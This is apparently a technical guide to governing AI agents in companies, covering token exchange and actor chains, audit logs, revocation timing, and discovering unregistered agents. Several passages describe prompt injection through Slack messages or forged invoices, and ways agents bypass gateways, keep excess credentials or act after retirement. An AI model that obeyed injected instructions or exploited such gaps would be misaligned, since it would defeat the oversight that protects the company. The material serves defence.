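A company that already has a good authorization server is usually better off with a gateway that validates and exchanges tokens. The gateway then needs one credential of its own for the exchange, and the authorization server can limit which services the gateway may request tokens for. The company can keep stored credentials for services that accept nothing else.

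### When an approved purchase brings too much access

All these checks happen before the call, but a call can also be dangerous because of what it returns. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, study agents that obtain cloud computers, accounts, credentials or other agents during a task. In their example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer. The price, order and delivery are all correct, so a gateway that checked only the purchase would approve it, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks.

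A spending limit wouldn't stop an agent from enrolling four free workers under four names when its task allows only one. It also wouldn't stop an agent from returning a purchase for a refund and keeping a credential that still works.

Zhu and Wang propose a second decision after delivery. A broker, a program between the agent and the provider, holds whatever the provider returns. It checks with the provider what the new resource can do, and compares this with the limits of the task and everything the agent already has. The broker lets the agent use the resource only after this comparison, through a reference that doesn't reveal the credential. It checks again before each protected use.

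They prove eight safety properties of this design, including that no one can get around a limit by splitting a purchase. In their tests, a reference version accepted all 20 safe sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. MCP client components from Codex and Gemini completed 54 scripted local calls. A further test connected MCP to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both safe cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized request to start a container.

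The design worked as intended on cases Zhu and Wang prepared in advance. The Docker test included only two safe cases, so it gives little evidence of how often the design would obstruct legitimate work. The proofs also assume that every purchase and every later use passes through the broker, and that the provider's description of the resource is complete, which is a demanding requirement for an outside vendor.

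Cloud providers already have part of this. As Zhu and Wang note, AWS requires one permission to start a computer and another to attach a particular role to it. A company can get much of the benefit now by letting agents start computers but not choose which roles the computers get.

### Calls that a gateway doesn't stop

A gateway can't check a call that doesn't pass through it. If a payment service also accepts connections from elsewhere on the company network, an agent with a copied API key can call it directly. The service should accept connections only from the gateway, and only tokens issued for that service. AWS has a setting like this for agents and tools it hosts.

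Local MCP servers are harder for a gateway to cover. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server that runs as a program on an employee's laptop normally takes its credentials from the laptop's settings. The agent's calls to it never cross the network. If the local server uses an API key to reach a vendor on the Internet, that call may bypass the company's gateway too.

A harmful call can also pass every check. MCP Blog (2026) describes an agent that reads a malicious instruction in Slack and then requests data from a calendar server. The token is valid and the user has access, so the server can't distinguish this request from one the user wanted. A forged invoice for $420 could pass the payment gateway in the same way, because the client, the employee and the amount are all acceptable.

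Low limits reduce the loss, as does restricting payments to suppliers the company already knows. A person can confirm larger payments. Since July 2026, an MCP server can respond to a call by asking for confirmation. The client then asks the user and repeats the call with the answer. Supabase welcomed the feature as a way to ask before a query deletes data. But a malicious client could supply the answer without asking anyone. To be sure the employee has confirmed a payment, the payment service should contact them through its own app or website, where the agent can't answer for them.

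## How can logs show which agent acted, and how is its access withdrawn?

Suppose the finance team discovers that the $420 payment for invoice INV-2041 went to the wrong supplier. The payment service's log has this entry:

```
2026-11-17 14:02:11  user=U019488227  create_payment  INV-2041  $420  allowed
```

The log line would be the same whether the employee entered the payment in the company's finance system, Ledgerly made it at the employee's request, or Ledgerly made it after reading a forged invoice. A script on the laptop or a thief with a stolen session would also have left that line. Audit logs usually look like this when an agent calls an API for someone, according to WorkOS's *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026).

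The service could at least log the client ID from the access token, which would show that the request came through Ledgerly. But employees also use Ledgerly by hand, and if it has both a "Pay" button and an agent that can pay, requests from both carry the same client ID.

### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways for an agent to use an employee's rights. In impersonation, the service that receives the token can't tell the agent from the employee. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that the agent is acting for the employee.

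Impersonation isn't always an attack. A company may choose it because an older service can only handle ordinary users. But it guarantees a log like the one above. Under delegation, the token can identify three parties:

| Field | Whom it identifies | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | The person or system whose authority the agent is using | The employee |
| `client_id` | The OAuth client that requested the token | Ledgerly |
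| `act` (actor) | The party using that authority | The agent inside Ledgerly that makes payments |

Engineers disagree about whether the last two are separate. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's identity in `client_id`. McGuinness objects that a client ID doesn't identify an actor, because one registration can cover many agents and a request may pass through other services. If every agent has its own registration, both approaches identify the same agent, but if Ledgerly runs several agents under one client ID, only a separate actor field can distinguish them.

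The actor field can also record one agent calling another. Suppose the employee talks to Ledgerly's review agent, which finds the unpaid bill and asks Ledgerly's payment agent to pay it. The token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.company.example",
  "sub": "U019488227",
  "client_id": "https://ledgerly.example/oauth/client.json",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "scope": "payments:create",
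  "jti": "b7c2f1d8",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://ledgerly.example",
    "sub": "agent-payments-03",
    "act": {
      "iss": "https://ledgerly.example",
      "sub": "agent-review-11"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the payment agent, which is making the call. The nested one is the review agent, which called it.

Jones and colleagues restrict a service's access decisions to the token's top-level fields and the outermost actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". When a gateway exchanges a token, the gateway becomes the outermost actor, and `client_id` also identifies the gateway because it requested the new token. The payment service behind the gateway can still log Ledgerly as an earlier actor, but the gateway has to enforce any rule about Ledgerly.

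Earlier actors in the chain are also weaker evidence of who acted. McGuinness warns that an authorization server can copy them into a new token without having authenticated them. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking such a chain across several exchanges. They propose six sets of rules, some of which let a service see only part of the chain.

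A company can't assume that its authorization server records the actor, because the standard leaves this to the server. An appendix to the standard rules out delegation when the request contains no separate token for the actor, although the main text describes a server simply recording who made the exchange.

### An entry that answers the question

With the token above, the payment service could write this instead:

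```
{
  "time": "2026-11-17T14:02:11Z",
  "transaction": "5f0c2b9e",
  "actor": ["https://ledgerly.example", "agent-payments-03"],
  "actor_name": "Bill Payer",
  "called_by": ["https://ledgerly.example", "agent-review-11"],
  "on_behalf_of": ["https://auth.company.example", "U019488227"],
  "client": "https://ledgerly.example/oauth/client.json",
  "authority": { "scope": "payments:create",
                 "token_id": "b7c2f1d8", "policy": "v14" },
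  "action": "create_payment",
  "resource": "INV-2041",
  "amount": 420,
  "decision": "allowed"
}
```

Ledgerly's payment agent acted on invoice INV-2041 for the employee, through the Ledgerly client and with permission to create payments. The investigators can now rule out the finance system and ask Ledgerly's vendor about two particular agents. The policy version lets them check which rules applied that day, even if an administrator has since changed them.

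The log entry identifies the agent by both issuer and identifier, because the identifier is unique only within its issuer. It includes the display name only for convenience. Carleton's August draft of the Workload Authorization Grant (WAG) rules out using display names for attribution as well as for permissions. If someone renames Bill Payer to Invoice Helper, a search for the new name misses everything the agent did under the old one. Another agent may later take the old name and appear to have made the old payments.

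The entry also records the token's ID rather than the token itself, because anyone who can read a bearer token in a log can use it until it expires, and companies often copy logs to monitoring tools, backups and outside analysts. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging an identifier or a hash, which is enough to find the same token in another system's records. Under WAG, the authorization server would log the ID of the platform's statement when it issues a token, and the resource server would log the agent's identifier and the properties the server relied on.

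For agents in general, Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum for audit records:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the requested action and the decision
- the time, and an identifier that links related records
- any check of the agent's condition or risk that influenced the decision
- any revocation or other remedy, and its cause

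The payment entry includes the scope, the policy version and a separate client ID, which aren't on the list. It lacks the sixth item because no risk check influenced the decision. A revocation would have its own record.

Kasselman and colleagues also require the records to be tamper-evident. Commonly, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so if someone edits an entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every hash, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system.

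Under the same draft, the agent should have the authorization server request the user's approval, for example through a phone notification. A click in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorization. The log can then include the approval's ID. According to the draft, the existing protocol for such requests isn't very well suited to approvals in the middle of a task.

### Naming the agent on the consent screen

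Ordinary OAuth consent names the client, so an employee who approves Ledgerly doesn't choose between its agents. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, propose adding the agent to the request:

1. The client sends the employee to the authorization server with a new parameter, `requested_actor`, which contains the agent's identifier.
2. The server checks that it recognises the agent. The consent screen should show the client, the agent and the permissions.
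3. After approval, the server issues a code that works only for this employee, client and agent.
4. The client redeems the code with its PKCE verifier and an `actor_token`, which proves the agent's identity.
5. The server checks that this is the agent the employee approved. It then issues an access token that identifies the employee, the client and the agent.

The check in step 5 prevents one agent from redeeming an approval meant for another. An employee could approve the payment agent and refuse the review agent, and the log would distinguish the two agents.

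But the server has to recognise the agent in step 2, so an unregistered agent can't use this method until someone gives it an identity. The draft doesn't specify how the agent gets its actor token. It also covers only delegation from the user to an agent, and doesn't explain how a user could later revoke one agent's access.

The log can also name the wrong agent, because the server gives the access token to the client, which makes the calls. The token records only which agent proved its identity when the server issued it. If Ledgerly reused the payment agent's token for another agent, the log would still name the payment agent. The token in the draft's example lasts an hour.

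Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft expired on 26 February 2026, although WorkOS still described it as in progress two months later. WorkOS expects the draft's main ideas to survive in some form. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed combining evidence of consent with delegation through several agents. Microsoft's Entra already puts agent-specific fields in its tokens, according to WorkOS, but other vendors don't use them, and Entra's flow doesn't ask the user to approve a named agent in the browser.

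### Following one payment through internal services

A payment service may use several programs to check the supplier, reserve the money and send it. If each program passes Ledgerly's access token to the next, a thief who finds the token in a crash report could start a new payment for a different amount.

Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, replace the access token at the company's boundary. The gateway sends it to an internal token service and receives a signed token for this payment alone, which the programs pass along:

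```
{
  "aud": "company.example",
  "txn": "5f0c2b9e",
  "sub": "U019488227",
  "req_wl": "gateway.company.example",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "tctx": { "invoice": "INV-2041", "amount": 420 },
  "rctx": { "req_ip": "203.0.113.8" },
  "iat": 1794924131,
  "exp": 1794924251
}
```

`txn` identifies the transaction, and `req_wl` identifies the program that requested the token. `tctx` holds details that must not change, and `rctx` describes the original request. If one program raises a payment to $42,000, the next can compare that with the signed amount in `tctx` and refuse. Each program logs the `txn` value, so an investigator can find every step of the payment with one search.

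Transaction tokens should last minutes or less, and they work only inside the company. The basic format has no field for the agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) copies the actor from the access token and adds a field, `agentic_ctx`, which contains the current agent and the number of steps so far.

Raut keeps `act` unchanged for the whole transaction, even when a second agent takes over, whereas the outermost `act` in Jones and colleagues' standard identifies the current actor. A log tool that reads both formats the same way could attribute the payment agent's calls to the review agent.

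A log entry without an actor may also record a call made by an agent. When an agent works on its own behalf, as the nightly payment matcher does, Raut puts the agent in `sub` and normally leaves out `act`, so a search for entries with an actor would miss the agent's calls.

Several programs, companies and agents may each hold part of the record. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another IETF draft, has each participant write its own records, pass along the information that links the records and, optionally, send evidence to an independent log. An independent log would be most useful for payments between companies, where neither side has a reason to trust the other's records.

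### Delegation chains that agents sign themselves

With token exchange, the authorization server writes the chain of actors. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which the participants sign it themselves. The token grows by one signed block at each step:

1. The employee's system signs the first block. It might allow Ledgerly to read invoices and spend up to $500, with at most three delegations.
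2. The review agent adds a block that lets the payment agent spend up to $420, and gives a purpose, such as "pay INV-2041".
3. The payment agent can add a final block with a hash of the result and the cost.

Each delegation can narrow the permissions but never widen them. The receiving service checks every signature without having to contact an authorization server, though it may have to fetch the signers' public keys. Prakash says that OAuth tokens carry no record of delegation, which overlooks the nested actors described above. This scheme differs from OAuth's nested actors mainly in that each agent signs its own step.

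The protocol adds little time or data. On one computer, it raised the average time of an MCP call from 0.30 to 0.52 milliseconds. In ten runs where one agent delegated to another, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it added 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds, or 0.086%. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. The MCP test didn't cross a real network, so fetching a key from a distant server could take much longer than the check itself.

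Prakash's implementation also rejected all 600 attacks in a test that covered six kinds of attack. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four kinds but not excessive delegation or a missing purpose. Those two break rules of Prakash's own protocol, so the comparison shows little about ordinary tokens.

Someone still has to add up what the agents spend, because the spending limit isn't a running total. The final block is the agent's own account of its work unless the delegator or an outside party checks it and adds a signature. Every service that receives the token must also support the protocol. For a company whose services already use OAuth, a correct `act` field is probably the better first step.

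### Five ways to withdraw access

Once the log identifies the agent, the company may want to stop it. The available methods take effect at different times, and each leaves a gap:

| Method | What it stops | When it takes effect | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the token expire | All use of that token | At its expiry time | Calls before then, or new tokens from a refresh token |
| Revoke the token | Use of that token | At once if the service asks the authorization server; otherwise at expiry | Use of tokens obtained from it by exchange |
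| Block at the gateway | The agent's or client's calls through the gateway | At the next call | Calls that bypass the gateway |
| Disable the client | New tokens for every agent under that client ID | At the next token request | Use of access tokens already issued |
| Send a shared security signal | Whatever access the recipient withdraws | When the recipient acts on it | Access at services that don't subscribe |

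How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how the service checks tokens. If the service only verifies the token's signature, it can't detect that the authorization server has revoked the token. It can instead use introspection, which means checking with the authorization server that the token is still active. Revocation then takes effect promptly, but introspection can add a request to every call and makes the service depend on the authorization server being available.

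Revoking a token also doesn't necessarily revoke tokens obtained by exchanging it. Jones and colleagues treat token exchange as a one-time event that creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Ledgerly's token has already been exchanged, revoking it may leave the gateway's token for the payment service working.

The gateway is usually the quickest place to stop an agent. But if the token identifies only Ledgerly, the gateway can't block the payment agent without blocking the review agent too. Disabling the client also blocks both agents, but this is useful when an attacker has stolen tokens from the whole product.

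Kasselman and colleagues recommend the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, a standard that lets one company's systems notify another's of changes. It works with two sets of event types, one for changes to sessions and access (CAEP) and one for security incidents involving accounts (RISC). If the company's identity provider reports that it has revoked the employee's session, the accounting service should end its own session, discard cached tokens or check its policy again.

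Under the draft, a recipient must not keep using access that the signal has invalidated. But subscribing is optional, and the draft requires action only "without undue delay", with no time limit. A company should ask each vendor which signals it accepts and measure how long the vendor takes to respond to them.

Kasselman and colleagues also present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation, and Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour. With this approach, nobody has to maintain a list of revoked tokens. It is reasonable for an agent that reads documentation, but harder to accept for one that makes payments, which can do a lot of damage before its token expires.

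### How an agent can work for 65 minutes after retirement

When a company retires an agent that uses WAG, the agent platform stops signing statements about it. Carleton's August draft defines no signal for notifying the authorization server that the agent has been retired, so statements the platform has already signed remain usable.

Suppose a statement lasts 5 minutes and an access token lasts 60:

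| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The platform signs a statement for the payment matcher |
| 12:00:01 | An administrator retires the agent |
| 12:04:59 | Someone redeems the statement for an access token |
| 13:04:59 | The access token expires |

The longest remaining access is the sum of the two lifetimes:

5 minutes + 60 minutes = 65 minutes

An agent that stops when told will make no calls in those 65 minutes. If the platform can't stop the program, or a thief has copied the statement, calls can continue for the full period. At the gateway limits in the earlier example, 60 payments a minute of up to $500 each, an agent could spend up to $1.95 million in that time.

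Shortening the access token's lifetime helps most. With 10-minute tokens, the maximum falls to 15 minutes, whereas keeping 60-minute tokens and cutting the statement's lifetime to 1 minute leaves it at 61 minutes. However, an agent running for 24 hours then needs at least 144 tokens per service instead of 24, and an outage at the platform or authorization server interrupts its work sooner. Carleton therefore recommends making statement lifetimes as short as availability allows.

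Downstream access may continue beyond 65 minutes. If a gateway exchanges the access token just before it expires, the new token may outlast it. Tulshibagwale and colleagues also let a transaction token outlive the token that the gateway presented, so a payment already in progress may finish after that token expires.

A company that needs to stop an agent faster can block the agent's exact identifier at the gateway and the service. Removing the agent's platform from the authorization server's list of trusted issuers would stop every agent on that platform from getting new tokens, but existing tokens would remain valid.

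Carleton points out that when an agent is retired, its documents and records need a new owner. Someone also has to find and cancel any API keys the agent created, because they don't expire with the agent's token.

### Why did the agent make the payment?

A complete log entry for the $420 payment shows that the service received a valid token for Ledgerly's payment agent and allowed the call. It can't show that the agent itself used the token, because a thief with a copy of the token would leave the same entry. Requiring proof of possession limits the possible callers to those who could use the agent's private key.

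The entry also can't show why the agent paid. The employee may have asked for the payment, the model may have confused two suppliers, or a forged invoice may have contained an instruction to pay. The Agent Identity Protocol requires a purpose for each delegation, but a service checks only that the field isn't empty, and a misled agent could honestly write "pay INV-2041".

To investigate further, the company needs the conversation and documents that the agent gave the model before the call, linked to the payment by its transaction ID. These records might reveal the forged invoice, though they can't prove which sentence caused the model to choose the payment tool. They may also contain personal and confidential information, so the company should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. Ledgerly's vendor holds these records, so the contract should state how long the vendor keeps them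 and how quickly investigators can get them.

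## How can a company find agents that nobody registered?

To withdraw an agent's access, a company needs something to act on, such as a token to revoke or a client ID to block. It has neither for an agent it has never heard of, so it has to look for traces the agent leaves in other systems. Each kind of trace has gaps:

| Where to look | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Consent grants at the identity provider | Which clients have which permissions at which services | Approvals recorded only by a vendor, and copied API keys |
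| Connected-app lists at vendors | Clients that employees connected directly to that vendor | Personal accounts, and vendors the company doesn't know its staff use |
| API and gateway logs | Actual calls, usually with a time and often a client ID | Calls that bypass the gateway, and agents using a person's session |
| Network traffic | MCP messages between company computers and remote servers | Local servers, and computers the company doesn't manage |
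| Configuration files on staff computers | Installed agents and the MCP servers in their settings | Products the scanner doesn't recognise |

### Grants and connected apps

Consent grants are a good place to start because the identity provider already has them. Microsoft's developer documentation shows how one query in Microsoft Entra can list the permissions that a given client holds at a given MCP server. For a first review, listing every grant and sorting by permission is more useful, because a client that can send email or change invoices deserves attention before one that reads a calendar.

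The list doesn't show which clients are agents, since a scheduling plug-in and an agent both appear as a name with some permissions. It also includes clients that people no longer use. An employee may have tried an agent once in March, but the grant could still work in November. The Vercel breach showed that these forgotten grants are worth removing.

When a vendor records approvals itself, they appear only in that vendor's list of connected apps, so the company has to check each vendor's list separately. The list for the company's workspace won't include connections from employees' personal accounts.

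### Logs and network traffic

Logs show which clients are active, but the details recorded vary by gateway. The fields in Cloudflare's *MCP Portal Logs* include the caller's network address and country, which can help tell whether a call came from a vendor's data centre or an employee's laptop. Aembit's *How to review MCP Authorization Tracing* describes a live view of authorization requests for errors that don't appear in the stored records.

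The name an MCP client gives itself is less dependable. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client should include its name with every request, but a server rejects only requests that lack the protocol version or the client's capabilities, so an agent can work normally without ever sending a name.

Agents can also be hard to distinguish from other callers in logs. Microsoft says the activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the API for its email, files and directory, record an agent with its own identity as an application, or as a user if it has a user account. An administrator has to compare the entries with Entra's sign-in logs to tell which callers are agents.

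Network monitoring can find agents that never use the company's gateway. A company can route staff computers' Internet traffic through Microsoft's Global Secure Access service, which, according to Microsoft, records MCP methods such as `initialize`, `tools/list` and `tools/call`. The service also records message contents, so the company should limit who can read these logs. Entra Diff's *Configure Global Secure Access MCP firewall to secure Model Context Protocol traffic* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's instructions, recommends opening the response to an `initialize` message to see what tools a server offers.

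Searching only for `initialize` misses clients that use the July 2026 revision of MCP, which has no handshake. A company that writes its own detection rules should also look for tool calls and for the version and capability fields.

Another Microsoft feature, still in preview, traces an agent's traffic to a user, a device and a process. Microsoft's claim that companies get this "without deploying anything new" is true only for those that already use Global Secure Access. For local agents, the feature needs client software on each computer and TLS inspection, which decrypts traffic on its way to the Internet. Employees' own laptops probably aren't set up for either.

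None of this covers local MCP servers. If one calls a vendor's API, the network traffic may be an ordinary API request with no sign of MCP.

### Agents on staff computers

A company can find local MCP servers by searching the computers themselves. Microsoft's Defender security software looks for more than 20 agent products on Windows computers, including Claude Code, Cursor, ChatGPT's desktop app and OpenClaw. For some of these products, it also finds the settings for local and remote MCP servers. A settings file shows that someone configured a server, but not that an agent has used it.

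Defender's list of products doesn't include scripts that employees write, and it doesn't cover Macs. Microsoft says local discovery doesn't raise alerts, so someone has to check the inventory regularly.

An agent that works inside an employee's signed-in browser is the hardest to find. It needs no new grant, the service's log attributes its actions to the employee, and the traffic comes from the employee's usual browser. Monitoring software may detect the agent if it runs as a separate program, but may miss it if it runs as a browser extension. Hundreds of page requests in a few minutes, or activity while the employee is on holiday, can suggest an agent but do not prove there is one.

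### From a client ID to a decision

Suppose the company uses Entra as its identity provider, and an administrator finds this entry in the invoice API's log on a Monday morning:

```
2026-11-23T02:14:07Z  client=6f0d2c1e-58b7-4a39-9c41-d27e80b5a913
  user=U019488310  list_invoices  rows=1140  allowed
```

1. **Check the register.** The client ID isn't there. The entry names an employee, but reading 1,140 invoices at two in the morning looks like automated work.

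2. **Identify the client.** The administrator finds the client ID in Entra's sign-in logs. It belongs to an outside vendor's application called Month-End Helper, which has no agent identity of its own.

3. **Find the grants.** The query for consent grants has a field named `clientId`, but it expects the ID of the client's local record in Entra, called a service principal. Searching with the client ID from the log returns nothing, which the administrator could mistake for proof that no grant exists. With the right ID, the query finds permission to read and change invoices, granted by the employee in the log and two colleagues.

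4. **Find where it runs.** The calls come from the vendor's cloud. If they had come from the employee's laptop, the administrator could have looked for the process that made them.

5. **Ask the employee.** The employee works in procurement and connected the application in October to match invoices to purchase orders. Because it accepted a work login, the employee assumed that the IT department had approved it.

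6. **Find an owner.** The head of accounts payable is responsible for the invoice data and agrees to answer for the agent until 31 January. The employee remains the contact for day-to-day questions.

7. **Decide.** The agent only needs to read invoices, so the administrator removes its permission to change them and adds it to the register. Tokens that the vendor already holds may keep the old permission until they expire.

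If the head of accounts payable had refused, the administrator would have deleted all three grants and blocked the client ID. The company would also have had to ask the vendor to delete the invoices it had already copied, because revoking access doesn't delete those copies.

This case was fairly easy because the log had both a client ID and a user. A shared API key can be traced only to the program that first received it. To find what else uses the key, the administrator can give each known program a new key, disable the shared one and see which calls fail. This usually works quickly, but it may interrupt something important, so it's better to do it outside busy periods.

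### How far to restrict an unknown agent

Blocking every unfamiliar client is rarely necessary while the company finds out what it is. There are five possible responses, from mildest to strictest:

| Response | When it is suitable | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The agent reads only public or low-value data | It may start doing something else before anyone checks again |
| Limit to reading | The agent looks useful, but nobody has reviewed it | It can still copy data |
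| Require an owner | Employees rely on it for real work | Someone may accept responsibility without checking what it does |
| Suspend | Nobody claims it by the deadline, or its calls have no clear explanation | Legitimate work stops |
| Block | The agent is malicious, or the company has decided against it | It may return under another identity |

A company should suspend an unknown agent that can make payments before looking for its owner. For an agent that only reads product documentation, a request for an owner within ten working days is probably enough.

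Limiting an agent to read-only access does little to protect confidential data. The attackers who used Drift's tokens did their damage by exporting records, which requires only read access. Limiting how many records an agent can retrieve per hour would help more against such an attack.

In Microsoft Entra, the person accountable for an agent can disable it, but only an owner or administrator can enable it again, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation. This is sensible, because wrongly disabling an agent usually does less harm than wrongly enabling one. Administrators should still be careful what they disable, because Entra agents come from a template called a blueprint, and disabling a shared blueprint everywhere can break agents at other organisations.

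Microsoft also recommends using report-only mode to test rules that block unapproved agents. This mode records what a rule would have blocked. But rules that target agent identities don't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, so a report may be empty just because the company's agents work that way.

### The cost of blocking by default

Microsoft's MCP firewall, also in preview, can block every remote MCP server that isn't on a list. Blocking unlisted servers is reasonable for payment systems, where an unknown agent could do serious harm before anyone noticed it. For other systems, the drawback is the time administrators spend reviewing requests for new connections. If 500 employees each request two new connections a year, the administrators receive 1,000 requests, or about four every working day. At half an hour each, that takes about two hours a day.

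Employees who have to wait for approval can instead put an API key into a local server, use a personal account, or let the agent work in their own browser session. The company is worst at detecting these workarounds. A strict rule can therefore reduce the number of agents in the company's records without reducing the number in use. It's difficult to measure how often this happens because the workarounds leave so few traces.

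In *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that consumers too will keep sharing credentials with agents unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path". This seems to apply at work as well, judging by Supabase's experience with owner-only connections.

Asking employees to approve each request themselves is a poor way to avoid the delay. Fisher and Galluzzo compare it to attacks that send a victim so many login prompts that the victim eventually approves one. A better compromise is a list of approved clients and servers that employees can use immediately, with a quick decision on any request that only involves reading low-risk data. The company can then reserve blocking by default for systems that move money or hold its most sensitive records.

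### What a registry should hold

The agent in the worked case needs a lasting entry, or the next administrator will have to repeat the investigation. A useful registry would record:

- the agent's identifier, the issuer of that identifier, and every client ID the agent uses
- the person who runs the agent and the person accountable for it
- its purpose, and the data and tools it may use
- the platform or computer where it runs
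- who approved it, and when the approval expires
- its last activity, and how to stop it

The identifiers matter most in an investigation because they connect the registry entry to the logs. Some registries don't require them. Semperis, which sells identity security software, says Microsoft's registry accepts an entry without an agent identity ID. Such an entry has a name and owners but no link to an identity in Entra.

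Microsoft divides the work between two products. Entra Agent ID gives an agent its own identity, like an employee's account. Microsoft says the agent registry is moving to Agent 365, where a company can view and manage its agents. Agent 365 became generally available on 1 May 2026, with previews of new features for discovering agents on staff computers and in the cloud (Microsoft, 2026).

Rencore, which sells governance software for Microsoft's products, builds a separate inventory by scanning Entra. Defender has its own list of the agents it finds on computers. The three differ in what they count and whom they name:

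| | Entra Agent ID | Defender's local inventory | Rencore's list of agent identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an agent gets in | A person or platform creates an identity for it | Defender finds a supported product | Rencore finds an identity in Entra |
| What counts as one agent | One agent identity | One combination of user, device and product | One agent identity |
| Who is named | Owners and an accountable sponsor | The user who runs it | Owners, with a count of those whose accounts are inactive |
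| Main gap | Agents without an Entra identity | Agents on other systems and unsupported products | Agents without an Entra identity |

Rencore's count of inactive owners is useful because an entry can look complete even when everyone named in it has left the company. The inventory also records when someone created the agent and when a scan first found it. A long gap between the two dates suggests that earlier checks missed the agent.

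Microsoft's network discovery labels an agent "managed" if it is in Entra Agent ID and "shadow" if it isn't. These labels don't show whether the company approved the agent. An approved agent with no Entra identity still counts as shadow, and a registered agent may never have been reviewed. If the setting "Users can create agent blueprints" is on, any employee can create a blueprint. According to Entra Diff, Microsoft has also been automatically moving Copilot Studio agents without an Agent ID to Entra Agent ID since September 2026. The migration gives an agent an identity, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company approved it.

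Several agents can also share one identity. Microsoft explains that in Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building agents, all the agents in a project share an identity until someone publishes them. An unpublished agent with access to real data can therefore be hard to distinguish from the others in its project.

Agents on other clouds are a further gap. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Microsoft's Agent 365 can synchronise its registry with Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, though this feature is still in preview. A company with agents on several platforms would then have fewer lists to check.

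### When the owner leaves or the approval expires

Entra separates an agent's owner, who manages it technically, from its sponsor, who is accountable for it and decides whether it should continue. Microsoft requires a sponsor for every agent identity and blueprint. The sponsor can be a group, which avoids a gap when one person leaves, but each member of a large group may assume that someone else is paying attention.

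If a sponsor leaves the company, Entra transfers the agent to the sponsor's manager. The agent therefore always has a listed sponsor, but the manager may know nothing about it. The company should start a review when the transfer happens and ask the manager to confirm the agent's purpose within, say, two weeks.

Administrators can also grant an agent its permissions through an access package with an end date. As the date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses that access. This is a good default because an agent shouldn't keep its access if nobody will take responsibility for it.

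Microsoft is also previewing a policy for inactive agents. It notifies the owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. The year between disabling and deletion gives people time to discover that they still need the agent.

The 90-day limit is a problem for agents that run once a quarter. An agent that closes the accounts on 1 July and next runs on 1 October is inactive for 92 days, so the policy could disable it two days before it's due. Meanwhile, an agent that nobody needs may stay active because it checks an empty mailbox every night. A company therefore needs to ask sponsors periodically whether an agent is still useful. Microsoft has a preview feature for this, and it can also enforce a minimum number of sponsors.

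### Sending agent records to other services

An entry in the company's registry doesn't automatically reach the accounting service or the project tracker. For employees, companies solve this with SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts at other services. The identity provider creates the accounts when someone joins and marks them inactive when the person leaves.

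Wahl, Zollner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)*, propose doing the same for agents. The authors work for Microsoft, Okta and a company called Nextident. Under their draft, the identity provider could send this record to the accounting service:

```
POST /Agents HTTP/1.1
Host: scim.accounting.example
Content-Type: application/scim+json

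{
  "schemas": ["urn:ietf:params:scim:schemas:core:2.0:Agent"],
  "externalId": "agent-0417",
  "displayName": "Month-End Helper",
  "agentUserName": "month-end-helper",
  "active": true,
  "owners": [{ "value": "2819c223" }]
}
```

The draft requires `displayName`, `agentUserName` and `active`. The value under `owners` is the accounting service's ID for the head of accounts payable, who must already have a record in that service. The service can put the agent in a group, as it would an employee, and give the group permission to read invoices. The identity provider withdraws the agent by changing `active` to `false`.

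However, the meaning of `active` depends on the service. One may cancel the agent's tokens at once, while another may only stop it from signing in again. A company should test how each service behaves before relying on it in an emergency.

The `owners` field is optional, and the draft's example agent doesn't have one. An owner may also be another agent, so following the chain of owners may not lead to a person. The schema has no fields for an OAuth client ID, a purpose or an expiry date, though services may add their own. Without a standard client ID field, the two sides need another way to match a record to the token an agent presents.

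SCIM can make it easier for a company to compare its own list of agents with a vendor's, but it can't discover an agent that the identity provider doesn't know about. If the vendor supports the new `/Agents` endpoint, the company could retrieve the vendor's list from it. The company would then need to find out why any agent appears on only one of the lists.

The draft is at an early stage and expires on 7 December 2026. *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (Abbey and Cohen, 2025), an earlier proposal, expired in April. Companies can use SCIM now to remove the accounts of employees who leave, but few vendors are likely to accept agent records yet.

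### Counting agents that nobody knows about

Surveys are a weak way to estimate how many unregistered agents a company has, because respondents can't count agents they haven't found. The survey by Postman, which sells API tools, is more useful for judging how prepared companies are to manage agents' credentials. But whether a company has a policy doesn't show how many agents it has, since even a company with a strict policy may have hundreds it doesn't know about.

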